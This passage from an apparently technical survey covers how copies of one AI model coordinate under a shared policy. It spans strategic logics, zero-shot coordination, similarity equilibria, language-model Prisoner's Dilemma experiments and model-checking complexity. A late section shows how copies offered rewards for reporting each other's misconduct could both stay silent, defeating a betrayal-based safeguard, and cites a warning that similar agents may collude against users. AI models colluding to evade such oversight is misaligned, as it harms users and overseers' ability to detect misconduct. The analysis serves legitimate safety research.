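Correlated plans can also fail when copies cannot tell which part of the plan is theirs. Farina describes correlation as a set of envelopes, each containing a deterministic strategy for every team member. The team picks one envelope at random before the game. Members of a free coalition know which strategy in the envelope is theirs, but two copies with equal contexts may read "one goes left, the other goes right" and not know which of them should go left. If each copy instead receives a note with only its own strategy, the policy "follow your note" carries out any correlated plan, and the copies achieve the full value v_Cor. When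 the notes differ, they act as role labels.

A single player with imperfect recall can also randomise in two ways, which correspond to common and private draws. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that results about teams are useful for such players. One example is c, which stood in for all the copies in the translation to ATL. It can pick one deterministic policy at random before the first call, which amounts to a common signal, or make a new random draw at every call, which amounts to private randomness.

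Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for a player with perfect recall, any random choice of a whole plan is equivalent to some way of choosing at random afresh at each decision. For copies bound to a single shared policy, the two methods differ, and neither is always better. If the copies randomly pick one policy at the start, they win the coin game with probability 1/2 and never choose differently from each other. If they draw afresh at each decision, they win with probability 1/4 and choose differently half the time. An analyst who allows only one method will underestimate what copies can achieve when they can use both.

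### When the opponents share a policy

Suppose two guards each choose the west or the east gate and stay there. Two couriers then see where the guards are, and each chooses a gate. A courier gets through if the gate they chose has no guard. The couriers achieve their goal, called "through", if at least one of them gets through.

If the guards can follow different strategies, one can take each gate, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F through is false. If they must share a strategy and have identical contexts, they end up at the same gate, and both couriers can take the other one. With guards 3 and 4 linked by ξ = {(3, 4)}, the formula

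⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩_ξ p. F through_p

is therefore true. In Strategy Logic, the same requirement is a single variable under the "for every strategy" quantifier:

⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ ⟦z⟧ (1, x)(2, y)(3, z)(4, z) F through

One of the examples Beutner and Finkbeiner use to introduce HyperSL has this pattern, with one agent against two others that use the same variable.

Under Beutner and Finkbeiner's sharing constraints, adding pairs of outsiders to ξ can only remove replies available to a coalition's opponents, so it never reduces what the coalition can achieve. Constraints on the coalition's own members never increase what it can achieve, so when both sides are constrained, the two effects work in opposite directions.

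To see that either can win, suppose the couriers also want to visit both gates, guarded or not. The couriers have identical contexts, as do the guards, and nobody makes random draws.

| Couriers | Guards | At least one gets through | Both gates visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | no | yes |
| Free | Sharing | yes | yes |
| Sharing | Free | no | no |
| Sharing | Sharing | yes | no |

When each side shares a single policy, the couriers gain the first ability and lose the second. We therefore cannot infer what copies can do against copies from what free couriers can do against free guards, or the reverse.

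Two comparisons hold whenever the goal itself contains no claims about ability. Any such goal that sharing couriers can reach against free guards, they can also reach against sharing guards. If free couriers cannot reach a goal even against sharing guards, then sharing couriers cannot reach it against either kind of guard. The second comparison gives a safe upper bound on what copies can achieve when some of the outsiders may also be copies.

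Binding the opponents too tightly is an easy mistake, and it overstates what the coalition can do. If the guards' prompts number them, they can cover both gates with the policy "west if your number is 1, otherwise east". Under HyperATL\*_S, both would still go to the same gate, because its shared strategies depend on the whole state. The couriers would wrongly appear to have a guaranteed way through.

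Private randomness also weakens the guarantee when the opponents are copies. It makes no difference when they are free, because a deterministic reply can produce every result that a random one can. Two guards who share a deterministic policy always go to the same gate, but if the policy has each of them toss a coin, they can end up at different gates. The couriers can then guarantee only a 1/2 probability of getting through, compared with 1 against deterministic copies and 0 against free guards.

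Opponents can lose from sharing a policy even when they have no need to coordinate. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, study a team that faces several adversaries, each with a payoff that does not depend on what the other adversaries do. They prove that the adversaries' total payoff depends only on how often each one takes each action, so correlating their actions does not increase it.

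In their example, two defenders and two attackers each choose one of two sites. An undefended site A is worth 0.8 to attacker 1 and 0.4 to attacker 2, and an undefended site B is worth 0.2 to attacker 1 and 0.6 to attacker 2. One defender at a site halves these values, and two reduce them to zero. In equilibrium, each defender guards A with probability 4/5, attacker 1 goes to A with probability 4/5, and attacker 2 always goes to B. The attackers then take a total of 0.64 on average.

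Now suppose the attackers are copies who cannot tell which of the two they are. They must both use the same probabilities, so attacker 2 can no longer specialise in B. If each defender guards B with probability q, the attackers' expected total is 1.2q when both go to A and 0.8(1 − q) when both go to B. The defenders do best with q = 0.4, which limits the total to 0.48. An analyst who assumed the attackers could use different probabilities would overestimate the damage by a third. The defenders lose nothing by sharing a policy, since they already used the same probabilities in the equilibrium.

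The coalition and its opponents may also be copies of the same model. HyperATL\*_S has no constraint linking members to outsiders, because an outsider who had to use the coalition's strategy would have no reply left to choose. The omission is harmless if the two sides can never have the same context, for example because every prompt names the copy's side. By the merging argument, one policy can then combine any coalition strategy with any reply. If their contexts can coincide, the standard semantics may again underestimate what the coalition can guarantee. In the matching task with two doors, player 1 cannot guarantee a match if player 2 chooses freely, but the two match under every policy if player 2 is a copy with the same context and neither makes random draws.

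## Choosing the same plan without agreeing on it first

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true when a winning joint plan exists, even if the members of A have no way to settle on the same one. At the two doors, (L, L) and (R, R) both solve the matching task, but two agents who each pick one of these plans separately may end up at different doors. Copies of one model share a procedure for choosing a plan, which should lead them to the same plan, depending on what each copy reads and how the software breaks ties. Copies that work for different users can also have conflicting interests. The usual equilibrium analysis of such conflicts considers what one copy would gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs, but a copy may be unable to change its behaviour alone.

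### The lever game

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) isolates the problem with a small game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. Choosing the same lever earns them 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth, while choosing different levers earns nothing. The players cannot talk and have no common labels for the levers, so nothing distinguishes the nine better levers from one another.

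A free coalition can guarantee a payoff of 1, since nine joint plans achieve it. But two players who each choose one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11. If both pull the odd lever, they always receive 0.9. Mixing the two approaches does not help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the average payoff is

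0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This function is convex, so its maximum on the interval from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends, and p = 1 gives the higher value.

The odd lever is a good choice only if the partner reasons the same way. If the partner's team trained together and happened to settle on one of the nine better levers, the odd lever earns nothing. A player who doesn't know which one the team chose can do no better than guess among the nine.

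### What the members need to know

Some logics distinguish between knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which strategy to use. For example, suppose an agent, a, has one attempt at opening a safe and does not know the code. In every state that a considers possible, some code opens the safe, so K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is true, where K_a means "a knows that". But no single code works in all those states. Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007), in *Constructive knowledge*, introduced operators for the stronger condition that one strategy works in all of them.

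For a coalition, the strength of this condition depends on which states the plan must work in. One version includes only the states that the members could not rule out if they pooled their information. Another, used in subjective ability, includes every state that at least one member cannot rule out. The strongest version requires common knowledge that the plan works.

Copies can pool information only if they have a way to share it. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) gives a semantics for ATL in which the members of a coalition always share what they know before acting. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) also combines pooled knowledge with coalition strategies, and mentions "incognito" members who contribute information but take no part in the vote. Either approach can suit copies that exchange messages. For copies without a channel,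 assuming shared knowledge overstates what they can do. In the prize task, for example, copy 2 would know where the prize is.

Even common knowledge that a plan works does not tell the members which plan to follow. At the two doors, both agents can know that (L, L) works and that (R, R) works, know that they both know it, and so on, and still go to different doors. Each agent also needs to know what the other will do. In the logic of Huang and van der Meyden, where the global state includes each agent's strategy, the following formula expresses that agent i knows agent j's strategy:

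∃x (e_σ(j)(x) ∧ K_i e_σ(j)(x))

Here e_σ(j)(x) means that j has the same strategy now as in the global state x. The formula is true if j has this strategy in every state that i considers possible. Most logics that combine ATL with knowledge cannot express this, because their states do not include the strategies the agents are following.

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007) make the same problem central to their definition of ability in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*. They count a team as jointly able to reach a goal only if its members know enough to reach it even when there are several incompatible plans. They object that some earlier definitions ignore coordination inside the coalition, while others, including those based on game theory, need a complete description of the agents' beliefs.

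Agents can sometimes choose the same plan by reasoning alone. Suppose a third door leads to a gallery with stairs down to both rooms, so that an agent in the gallery can join a partner in either room. The third door is at least as good as the other two whatever the partner does, so both agents can choose it without an agreement. With only the original two doors, the better choice depends on what the partner does. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, published by the Association for Symbolic Logic in 2017, concerns this kind of uncertainty, which arises because the players move simultaneously.

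### Other-play and its ties

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method for agents that must cooperate without having trained together. Suppose two developers use the same learning algorithm to train separate teams, then pair one agent from each team. This pairing is called cross-play. Ordinary training, called self-play, rewards a team for performing well with itself, so each team may learn a different convention. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. When robots from separate training runs are paired, they crash half the time.

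Other-play instead rewards a team for performing well with relabelled versions of itself. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, write the objective as

OP(π) = the average of XP(π, π̃) over all relabelled versions π̃ of π

where π is the joint policy of a team and XP is the average payoff in cross-play. A relabelling exchanges the names of states, actions or observations without changing the rules or rewards. In the lever game, relabellings permute the nine better levers. If both members of a team pull one of those levers, only one in nine relabelled versions matches them, so the plan scores 1/9. The odd lever has no equivalent, so pulling it scores 0.9, and other-play selects it.

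Relabelling cannot decide between two plans that are equally good but structurally different. Suppose two agents want to meet and there are three unmarked doors, one to a small room and two to a large room. "Take the only door to the small room" always works if both agents follow it, and so does "take either door to the large room". Both plans get the highest possible score in other-play, but an agent following one will never meet an agent following the other.

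Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play can fail in this way. They also suggest that such ties may explain an eight-point gap in the card game Hanabi between teams that trained together and teams of agents from separate runs. They add a function that breaks ties between the best plans, and prove that the extended method is optimal when the players have no common labels. But they do not regard this as a success, because the tie-breaking function is itself an arbitrary convention, and the original aim was to avoid those. They propose a stricter problem in which developers may agree on high-level ideas but may not share code, parameters or random seeds.

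It is hard to separate reasoning from convention. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) studies coordination between players who can rely only on their rationality. In the three-door example, one player might prefer the large room because more choices lead to it, while another might prefer the small room because its door is unique. Both reasons refer only to the structure of the problem, but the players would still need to agree on which reason counts.

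Small differences in payoff can keep other-play from detecting a tie. In an example from Muglich and colleagues, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Alice can turn a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. A correct guess scores 10 points for a cat and 11 for a dog, a wrong guess loses 10, and turning the light on adds 0.01. The best teams use the light, but half could learn that "on" means dog and half that it means cat.

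The rewards for cats and dogs differ, so no relabelling leaves all the rewards unchanged. Other-play then has no relabellings to average over and is the same as self-play. If both pets are equally likely, a team that shares a convention for the light earns about 10.5 on average. Two agents with opposite conventions lose about 10, so agents paired at random from equal numbers of both kinds of team average about 0.26. Removing the barrier earns 5.5 whatever the conventions. Muglich and colleagues therefore allow any relabelling that turns the best self-play policies into other best policies, even if it changes individual rewards. Exchanging "on" and "off" qualifies, so signalling with the light now scores badly and removing the barrier scores well.

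### When copies select the same plan

Copies of one model share code and parameters, which developers may not share in the stricter problem. Let g be a deterministic procedure that takes a description of a game and returns a joint plan. If two copies receive the same description, d, both compute g(d) and get the same plan. In the lever game, the rule "of the levers with the highest reward, pull the one listed first" earns them 1, while independent players have to settle for 0.9. The rule can be arbitrary because both copies break ties the same way, so it is enough that a good matching plan exists.

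Copies lose this advantage if the levers have no names and the software shuffles their order separately for each copy. The rule "pull the first lever that pays the most" then leads the two copies to different levers eight times in nine. No other rule for choosing among the nine better levers helps, because the shuffle makes a copy equally likely to pull any of them, whatever the other copy pulls. The copies are therefore in the same position as independent players, and the odd lever is again their best choice.

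If each lever has a serial number that both copies can read, the rule "among the levers with the highest reward, pull the one with the lowest serial number" works whatever order the levers are listed in. When both copies see the same list, this rule and the "first lever" rule both succeed every time, so a test that gives all copies the same prompt cannot show whether they will still coordinate when their prompts list the options in different orders.

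Copies can also break ties differently when each makes its own random draws. If each copy independently pulls lever k with probability pₖ, the copies pull the same lever with probability Σpₖ². Suppose each copy pulls the same one of the better levers 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other eight. The copies then match about 81% of the time, so their average payoff is about 0.81, less than the 0.9 they would earn from the odd lever. To beat 0.9, each would have to pull the favoured lever at least about 95% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have more opportunities to diverge, because each copy's sampled words become part of its own context.

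A shared policy does not require copies to choose alike when their contexts differ, even by one word. Labels that help copies split a task can therefore prevent them from matching. If the prompts say "you are agent 1" and "you are agent 2", the policy might lead each copy to choose the lever at its number on the list. Copies match reliably only if the policy ignores differences that are irrelevant to the choice, and whether it does depends on its training. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this by examining whether models look for salient options when they play with copies.

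Expecting others to make the same choice does not ensure that they will. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) considers Kantian players, who each choose as if everyone else will choose the same action. In one of its games, (C, C) and (E, E) are tied for the best outcome the players can reach by choosing alike. If one player chooses C and the other chooses E, both receive the worst payoff in the game.

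### When each copy has its own payoff

Coalition ability also does not account for whether the members want to carry out the plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

The two players can together guarantee a payoff of 2 each, so the ATL formula for that result is true. But each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which earns them 1 each. The equilibrium analysis assumes that only one player changes strategy at a time. If the players are two copies with the same context, a change in their shared policy changes both players' strategies.

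Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium that covers both cases and everything between them. They consider symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and exchanging the players does not change the payoffs. For each pair of players, a number bᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 gives the probability, from player i's point of view, that player j would make the same change as i. If all players currently use the strategy s and player i considers s′, then i expects player j to use the mixture

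σⱼ = bᵢⱼ s′ + (1 − bᵢⱼ) s

The profile (s, …, s) is a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative s′,

uᵢ(s, …, s) ≥ uᵢ(s′, σ₋ᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and σ₋ᵢ lists the mixtures for all the other players.

When every bᵢⱼ is 0, no other player switches strategy when player i does, and the definition reduces to symmetric Nash equilibrium. When every bᵢⱼ is 1, the right-hand side becomes uᵢ(s′, …, s′), so s must be at least as good for player i as any other strategy all players could share. Exact copies in equilibrium therefore play the best symmetric profile. Since players who share a strategy get the same payoff, this profile is also the best symmetric one for the group.

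In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players defect and one considers cooperating. The other would also cooperate with probability b, so the expected payoff from cooperating is 2b, compared with 1 for defecting. If both cooperate and one considers defecting, the other would also defect with probability b, so the expected payoff from defecting is b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, compared with 2 for cooperating. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff in both cases when b is greater than 1/2, so mutual cooperation is then the only similarity equilibrium. When b is less than 1/2, mutual defection is the only one.

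In the similarity equilibrium, exact copies have no conflict of interests, but their shared policy still limits them. In the splitting task, copies with the same context succeed only half the time, even with b = 1.

Real agents are rarely exact copies in this sense. Kundu and colleagues point out that they would need the same base model, the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. For agents that are merely similar, they prove that a player's equilibrium payoff can fall short of the best symmetric payoff by at most

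Rᵢ · (1 − ∏ bᵢⱼ), with j ranging over the other players

where Rᵢ is the difference between player i's highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The product is the probability that all the others join the change. If they do, player i receives the full payoff from the alternative, and if they don't, the payoff is lower by no more than Rᵢ. With ten players and a similarity of 0.99 between each pair, the possible loss is about 9% of the payoff range.

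Similarity can also remove a bad equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters receive 5 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare always receives 3, and one who hunts the stag alone receives nothing. Both hunting hares is a Nash equilibrium. But a hunter who considers switching to the stag expects the other to switch too with probability b, which gives an expected payoff of 5b. Hunting hares is therefore no longer a similarity equilibrium once b exceeds 3/5. In the lever game, similarity does not help the players choose among the nine better levers. Each gives an equilibrium for every value of b, so even exact copies need something else to break the tie.

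Some games have no similarity equilibrium for intermediate values of b. Kundu and colleagues give a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players always choose rock, switching to paper has an expected payoff of 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is more than the 1 they get from a tie whenever b is below 1. Always choosing paper or always choosing scissors fails for the same reason. Mixed strategies are not equilibria either, because players who always make the same choice tie every time, and a mixture earns less than a tie on average. With b = 1, all three actions give equilibria.

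### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues also tested how language models respond when told how similar another agent is to them. They asked nine models to maximise their own points in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told them that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The models could choose a probability for each action, and the researchers took ten samples for each setting.

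Six models moved from full defection at 0% to full cooperation at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. There were three exceptions:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, with a rate of 70%, and returned to full defection at 100%.
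- GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed the two actions at every level and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The six models' behaviour fits the theory fairly well. When the researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, with matching changes elsewhere, the theoretical threshold fell from 50% similarity to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost fully at somewhere between 10% and 30% similarity. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number does not change the theoretical threshold, and it made no clear difference to the models' behaviour. Gemini's switch from defection to cooperation also became sharper with more reasoning effort, as the theory predicts.

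The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. A second model, acting as a judge, found that they seldom appealed to the group's total payoff. As similarity rose, they argued more often from superrationality, the idea that players in the same position will reach the same decision and should take this into account. Most models assumed that if the other agent did not match them, it would defect, which puts the threshold at 50%. A few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did, which raises the threshold to 75% because a defector might then meet a cooperator. This difference may be one reason the models switched at different points.

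Other results fit the theory less well. In a public goods game with three players, the theoretical threshold is still 50%, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected.

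The source of the score also had little effect on the models' choices. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when told that the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent decides. Such scores mostly had no effect on DeepSeek and Gemma, but when the score was 100%, they too cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. At least some of the cooperation is therefore a response to the word "similar" rather than to evidence about the other agent.

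Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for five models from their answers to standard tests, and had the models play one another. Each player gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. The models averaged about 1.7 points when the scores were based on how often they agreed on personality or moral questions, and 1.02 when the scores were based on very difficult academic questions, where their answers often differed.

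### "My copy will do as I do"

Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should cooperate with a copy. Under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the action with the best expected result, counting the choice itself as evidence about what will happen. If two copies are certain to choose alike, cooperating is evidence that both will receive 2 and defecting is evidence that both will receive 1, so a player who follows this theory cooperates.

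Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count. One copy's output has no causal effect on the other's, so the probability q that the other cooperates is the same whichever action the first copy takes. Cooperating earns 2q on average, and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every q, even if the players are certain to choose alike. At 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini reasoned this way and concluded that defection was the dominant action and that the other agent, reasoning identically, would defect too.

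A causal theorist can accept that a pair of evidential reasoners will end up richer, but object that each would have been richer still by defecting, given what the other did. An evidential theorist can reply that the larger payoff was not really available, because an exact copy was never going to choose differently from its counterpart. A third position, functional decision theory, treats the choices of two copies as logically tied because both are outputs of the same procedure. Kundu and colleagues leave open which theory is correct and offer their equilibrium as a description of behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

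A developer who chooses one policy for both copies does not have to resolve this disagreement, because the choice causes both copies to cooperate or both to defect. The two theories then agree that cooperation is better for the pair. Claims about what copies can achieve under the best shared policy are about this kind of choice and do not depend on evidential reasoning. The disagreement returns when a copy decides for itself, or when each user controls only one copy's instructions. If a user adds "always defect" to one copy's prompt, that copy has a different context, and the other may keep cooperating.

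The definition of similarity equilibrium depends on how likely the other player is to make the same change, whether or not it runs the same model. Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, found the same pattern in more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when they expected the other player's decisions to match their own. Apparent effects of self-recognition came from this expectation.

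These results matter for safeguards that rely on agents betraying one another. Suppose a supervisor offers each of two copies a reward for reporting the other's misconduct, with the same payoffs as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Under the Nash analysis, both will report. But if each copy expects the other to make the same choice with probability p, staying silent is worth 2p on average and reporting is worth p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Copies that reason evidentially will therefore both stay silent if p is above 3/4. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties in this way. Replacing one copy with a different company's model would make reporting more likely only if it made the agents less confident that they would decide alike.

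## How hard it is to compute what a single-policy team can enforce

Requiring copies to share a policy leaves fewer plans to check. This reduces the computation when every copy sees the whole state, but when each copy sees only its own context, sharing can turn a question with an obvious answer into one that no known method answers efficiently. If the copies have memory, the question can even become undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case.

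### When every copy sees the whole state

Beutner and Finkbeiner check formulas of HyperATL\*_S with automata, machines that read an infinite run state by state and accept or reject it. Take a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_ξ p. φ in which φ contains no further strategic quantifiers. The algorithm first builds a deterministic automaton for φ, with transition function D. It then builds a second automaton that tracks a pair (q, s), where q is a state of the first automaton and s is a state of the game. Each step has the form

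(q, s) → ⋁ₐ ⋀_b (D(q, s), δ(s, a, b))

The disjunction ⋁ₐ lets the coalition choose any one joint action a, and the conjunction ⋀_b requires success against every joint action b by the outsiders. The sharing constraint only shortens the two lists of joint actions by removing those in which linked agents act differently.

In one of Beutner and Finkbeiner's examples, a scheduler grants or refuses work, and two workers each request work or stay idle. If the scheduler grants work, it starts at the next step when both workers request it and a step later when only one does. The three agents have eight joint actions. Requiring the two workers to choose the same action leaves four, including the fastest, in which the scheduler grants work and both workers request it.

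The slowest step of the algorithm is making an automaton deterministic, which can increase the number of its states doubly exponentially. A formula with one strategic quantifier needs this conversion once and stays within 2-EXPTIME, the same bound as for ATL\*. The running time is then at most 2^(2^f(n)), where n is the input size and f is a polynomial. Each further nested quantifier can add two more exponentials. The formula that compares the robots' shared and separate strategies has two quantifiers, so its bound is 4-EXPTIME. No fixed number of exponentials is enough for all formulas. This is also true of HyperATL\*, which has no sharing constraints, so the growth comes from comparing runs.

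Mogavero and colleagues prove that model checking for Strategy Logic is 2-EXPTIME-complete when formulas have a single goal, meaning that all the quantifiers and bindings come before one temporal formula. The formula that gives α and β the same strategy to avoid a failure has this form, so binding both to one variable does not raise the bound. For the full logic, no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time of model checking.

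Plain ATL takes much less computation to check. *ATL\*AS* (2025), which presents a new model checker for ATL\*, lists model checking for plain ATL as PTIME-complete, so the running time grows only polynomially. Copies that share a strategy based on the whole state act as one player, so an analyst can use an ordinary ATL model checker for them.

If ten copies with three actions each draw their actions at random, all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions can occur. But if the payoff depends only on how many copies take each action, a program needs to consider only 66 combinations of counts. *DelAC* (2026) uses this to compute equilibria between teams whose members share a randomised strategy, so the number of terms it must sum grows polynomially instead of exponentially with the number of players.

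Beutner and Finkbeiner implemented their algorithm in a tool called HyMASMC. Their first test used no sharing constraints and compared HyMASMC with an older tool for single-goal Strategy Logic. Both tools checked whether a scheduler can ensure that no process waits forever. With four processes, HyMASMC took 24 seconds and the older tool took 323. With five, HyMASMC took 347 seconds and the older tool did not finish within an hour.

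A second test did use them. For each of 12 existing models, Beutner and Finkbeiner generated 20 random formulas from each of five templates. One template was the robots' formula, which compares shared and separate strategies. For this template, HyMASMC averaged less than a second per formula on nine models, 2.3 seconds on a medium-sized scheduler model and 24.5 seconds on the largest scheduler model. It failed on a software development model with about 15,000 states, as it did for the other four templates. Beutner and Finkbeiner report running times but not whether the formulas held, and they note that some templates do not describe a realistic property of every model. The test therefore shows that such formulas are practical to check on small models, but not how often sharing slows a team down.

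HyMASMC cannot check the local-observation reading directly. HyperSL can express it, but HyperSL model checking is undecidable. In the decidable fragment that Beutner and Finkbeiner identify, each strategy variable can appear on only one run. A formula about copies needs its strategy variables on several runs, some to compare the copies' contexts and actions and another to state the goal, so it falls outside the fragment.

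### Counting memoryless policies

Suppose a team has ten members, each with five possible observations and three actions. A deterministic memoryless strategy assigns one action to each observation, so there are 3⁵ = 243 such strategies. Members of a free coalition can each choose their own, which gives the team 243¹⁰ = 3⁵⁰ joint strategies, or about 7 × 10²³. Copies bound to a single shared policy have only 243 policies to choose from, however many copies there are, and a program can test them all.

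If the operator numbers the copies from 1 to 10 and gives each copy its number with every observation, there are 50 different contexts instead of five. The copies then have 3⁵⁰ shared policies, exactly as many as the free coalition has joint strategies.

According to *STV+Reductions* (2021), model checking ATL with imperfect information and memoryless strategies ranges from Δ₂ᴾ-complete to PSPACE-complete, depending on the variant of the logic. A problem is in Δ₂ᴾ if a program could solve it in polynomial time given instant answers to questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Here, the solution is a strategy table, and so is a shared policy. The translation into a single player, c, turns the question about copies into an ordinary question about memoryless strategies, so sharing does not raise the upper bound.

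Sharing a policy can still make a particular question much harder to answer. Suppose an outsider chooses two neighbouring countries on a map and shows one to each of two copies. Each copy names one of three colours, and the copies win if the colours differ. A free coalition can always win by having one member say "red" and the other say "blue". Without labels to tell the copies apart, a deterministic shared policy must assign one colour to each country, and it wins against every choice exactly when no two neighbours have the same colour. Deciding whether a map has such a three-colouring is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large map.

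If the prompts number the copies, the policy "red if your number is 1, otherwise blue" wins on any map. Numbering them allows more policies but makes a winning one trivial to find, so the count of possible policies is a poor guide to how hard the question is.

### Copies that remember

A policy that uses memory has to choose an action for every possible observation history. With five possible observations per step, a copy that acts three times can have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 different histories. If three actions are available each time, that gives 3¹⁵⁵ policies, or about 10⁷⁴. If a run can go on forever, there are infinitely many policies. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) notes that model checking ATL\* is undecidable for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall. The paper approximates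 an answer by looking for parts of the model in which pieces of the formula are decidable.

These results concern free coalitions. Ehlers and Finkbeiner instead study processes that must all run the same program. They ask whether any such program satisfies a given specification in linear temporal logic, which is a synthesis problem. If all the processes received the same inputs in the same order, a designer could require identical outputs in the specification and use an ordinary synthesis method. Ehlers and Finkbeiner therefore consider rings, where each process sees all the inputs, ordered from its own position.

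On a ring, symmetry relates different runs to each other. If the inputs of one run are a rotation of the inputs of another, the outputs must be the same rotation. An automaton with finitely many states cannot check this, because it would have to compare two runs whose outputs may follow an arbitrarily long pattern. The algorithm avoids the comparison by choosing one representative from each set of rotated input histories:

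1. It strengthens the specification so that every rotation of it must hold as well.
2. It adds the condition that the outputs never become less symmetric than the inputs so far, which linear temporal logic can express.
3. It uses ordinary synthesis to find the combined behaviour of all the processes.
4. It keeps the outputs for the representative histories and fills in the rest by rotation.
5. It keeps only the first process's outputs, which define the shared program.

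The running time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification, as in ordinary synthesis, and exponential in the number of processes. Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the number of processes. For the lower bound, they write specifications that make each process output one cell of a Turing machine's tape, so that the ring has to simulate the machine.

The problem becomes undecidable when some processes cannot see all the inputs. For processes that may run different programs, synthesis is undecidable only if the system contains an information fork, a pair of processes that each read an external input the other cannot. In the simplest fork, two processes each receive their own start signal. Pnueli and Rosner showed how to write, for any Turing machine, a specification that requires each process to output the machine's successive configurations once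 it receives its signal. Programs that satisfy it exist exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

When two processes are arranged in a line, the first reads the external input and the second reads only what the first sends it. The first therefore has all the information the second can receive, so there is no information fork, and synthesis is decidable if the two programs may differ. Ehlers and Finkbeiner prove that synthesis is undecidable if the two programs must be the same.

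Their proof starts with a line of processes, each with three input wires. The first process receives both start signals and an unrelated external signal. It must pass on the second start signal and the unrelated signal, along with its own output. A program written only for the first position could use the other process's start signal, but a shared program cannot, because the wire that carries this signal in the first position carries the unrelated signal in the second. The program has no input that identifies its position, so it has to satisfy the specification in either one. A shared program for the line therefore exists exactly when programs for the original fork exist, which is when the Turing machine halts. Ehlers and Finkbeiner then replace the three wires with one that carries the three signals in turn, with a marker at the start of each group.

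An operator who passes one copy's output to another copy with the same prompt has built a line of this kind. If the prompts are labeled "stage 1" and "stage 2", the shared policy can contain a separate program for each stage, and the problem becomes decidable again.

Even without labels, a search can succeed in particular cases. Ehlers and Finkbeiner suggest limiting the number of states a program may have and giving a constraint solver the condition that processes act alike in situations they cannot distinguish. Raising the limit step by step would eventually find a program if one exists, but it would never prove that none does. A language model's context window has a fixed length, so the number of possible contexts is finite, but there are far too many to search exhaustively.

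For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information* adapts the common information approach from control theory. In this approach, an imaginary coordinator knows only the information that all the agents share, and gives them rules for acting on their private observations. When the agents must be identical, the coordinator gives them all the same rule. With ten agents, each with five possible private observations and three actions, there are 243 deterministic rules at each step, compared with 3⁵⁰ combinations if the agents can use different rules. But identical agents may need to act randomly, and then the coordinator has to choose probabilities from a continuous range.

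### Many copies as one forgetful player

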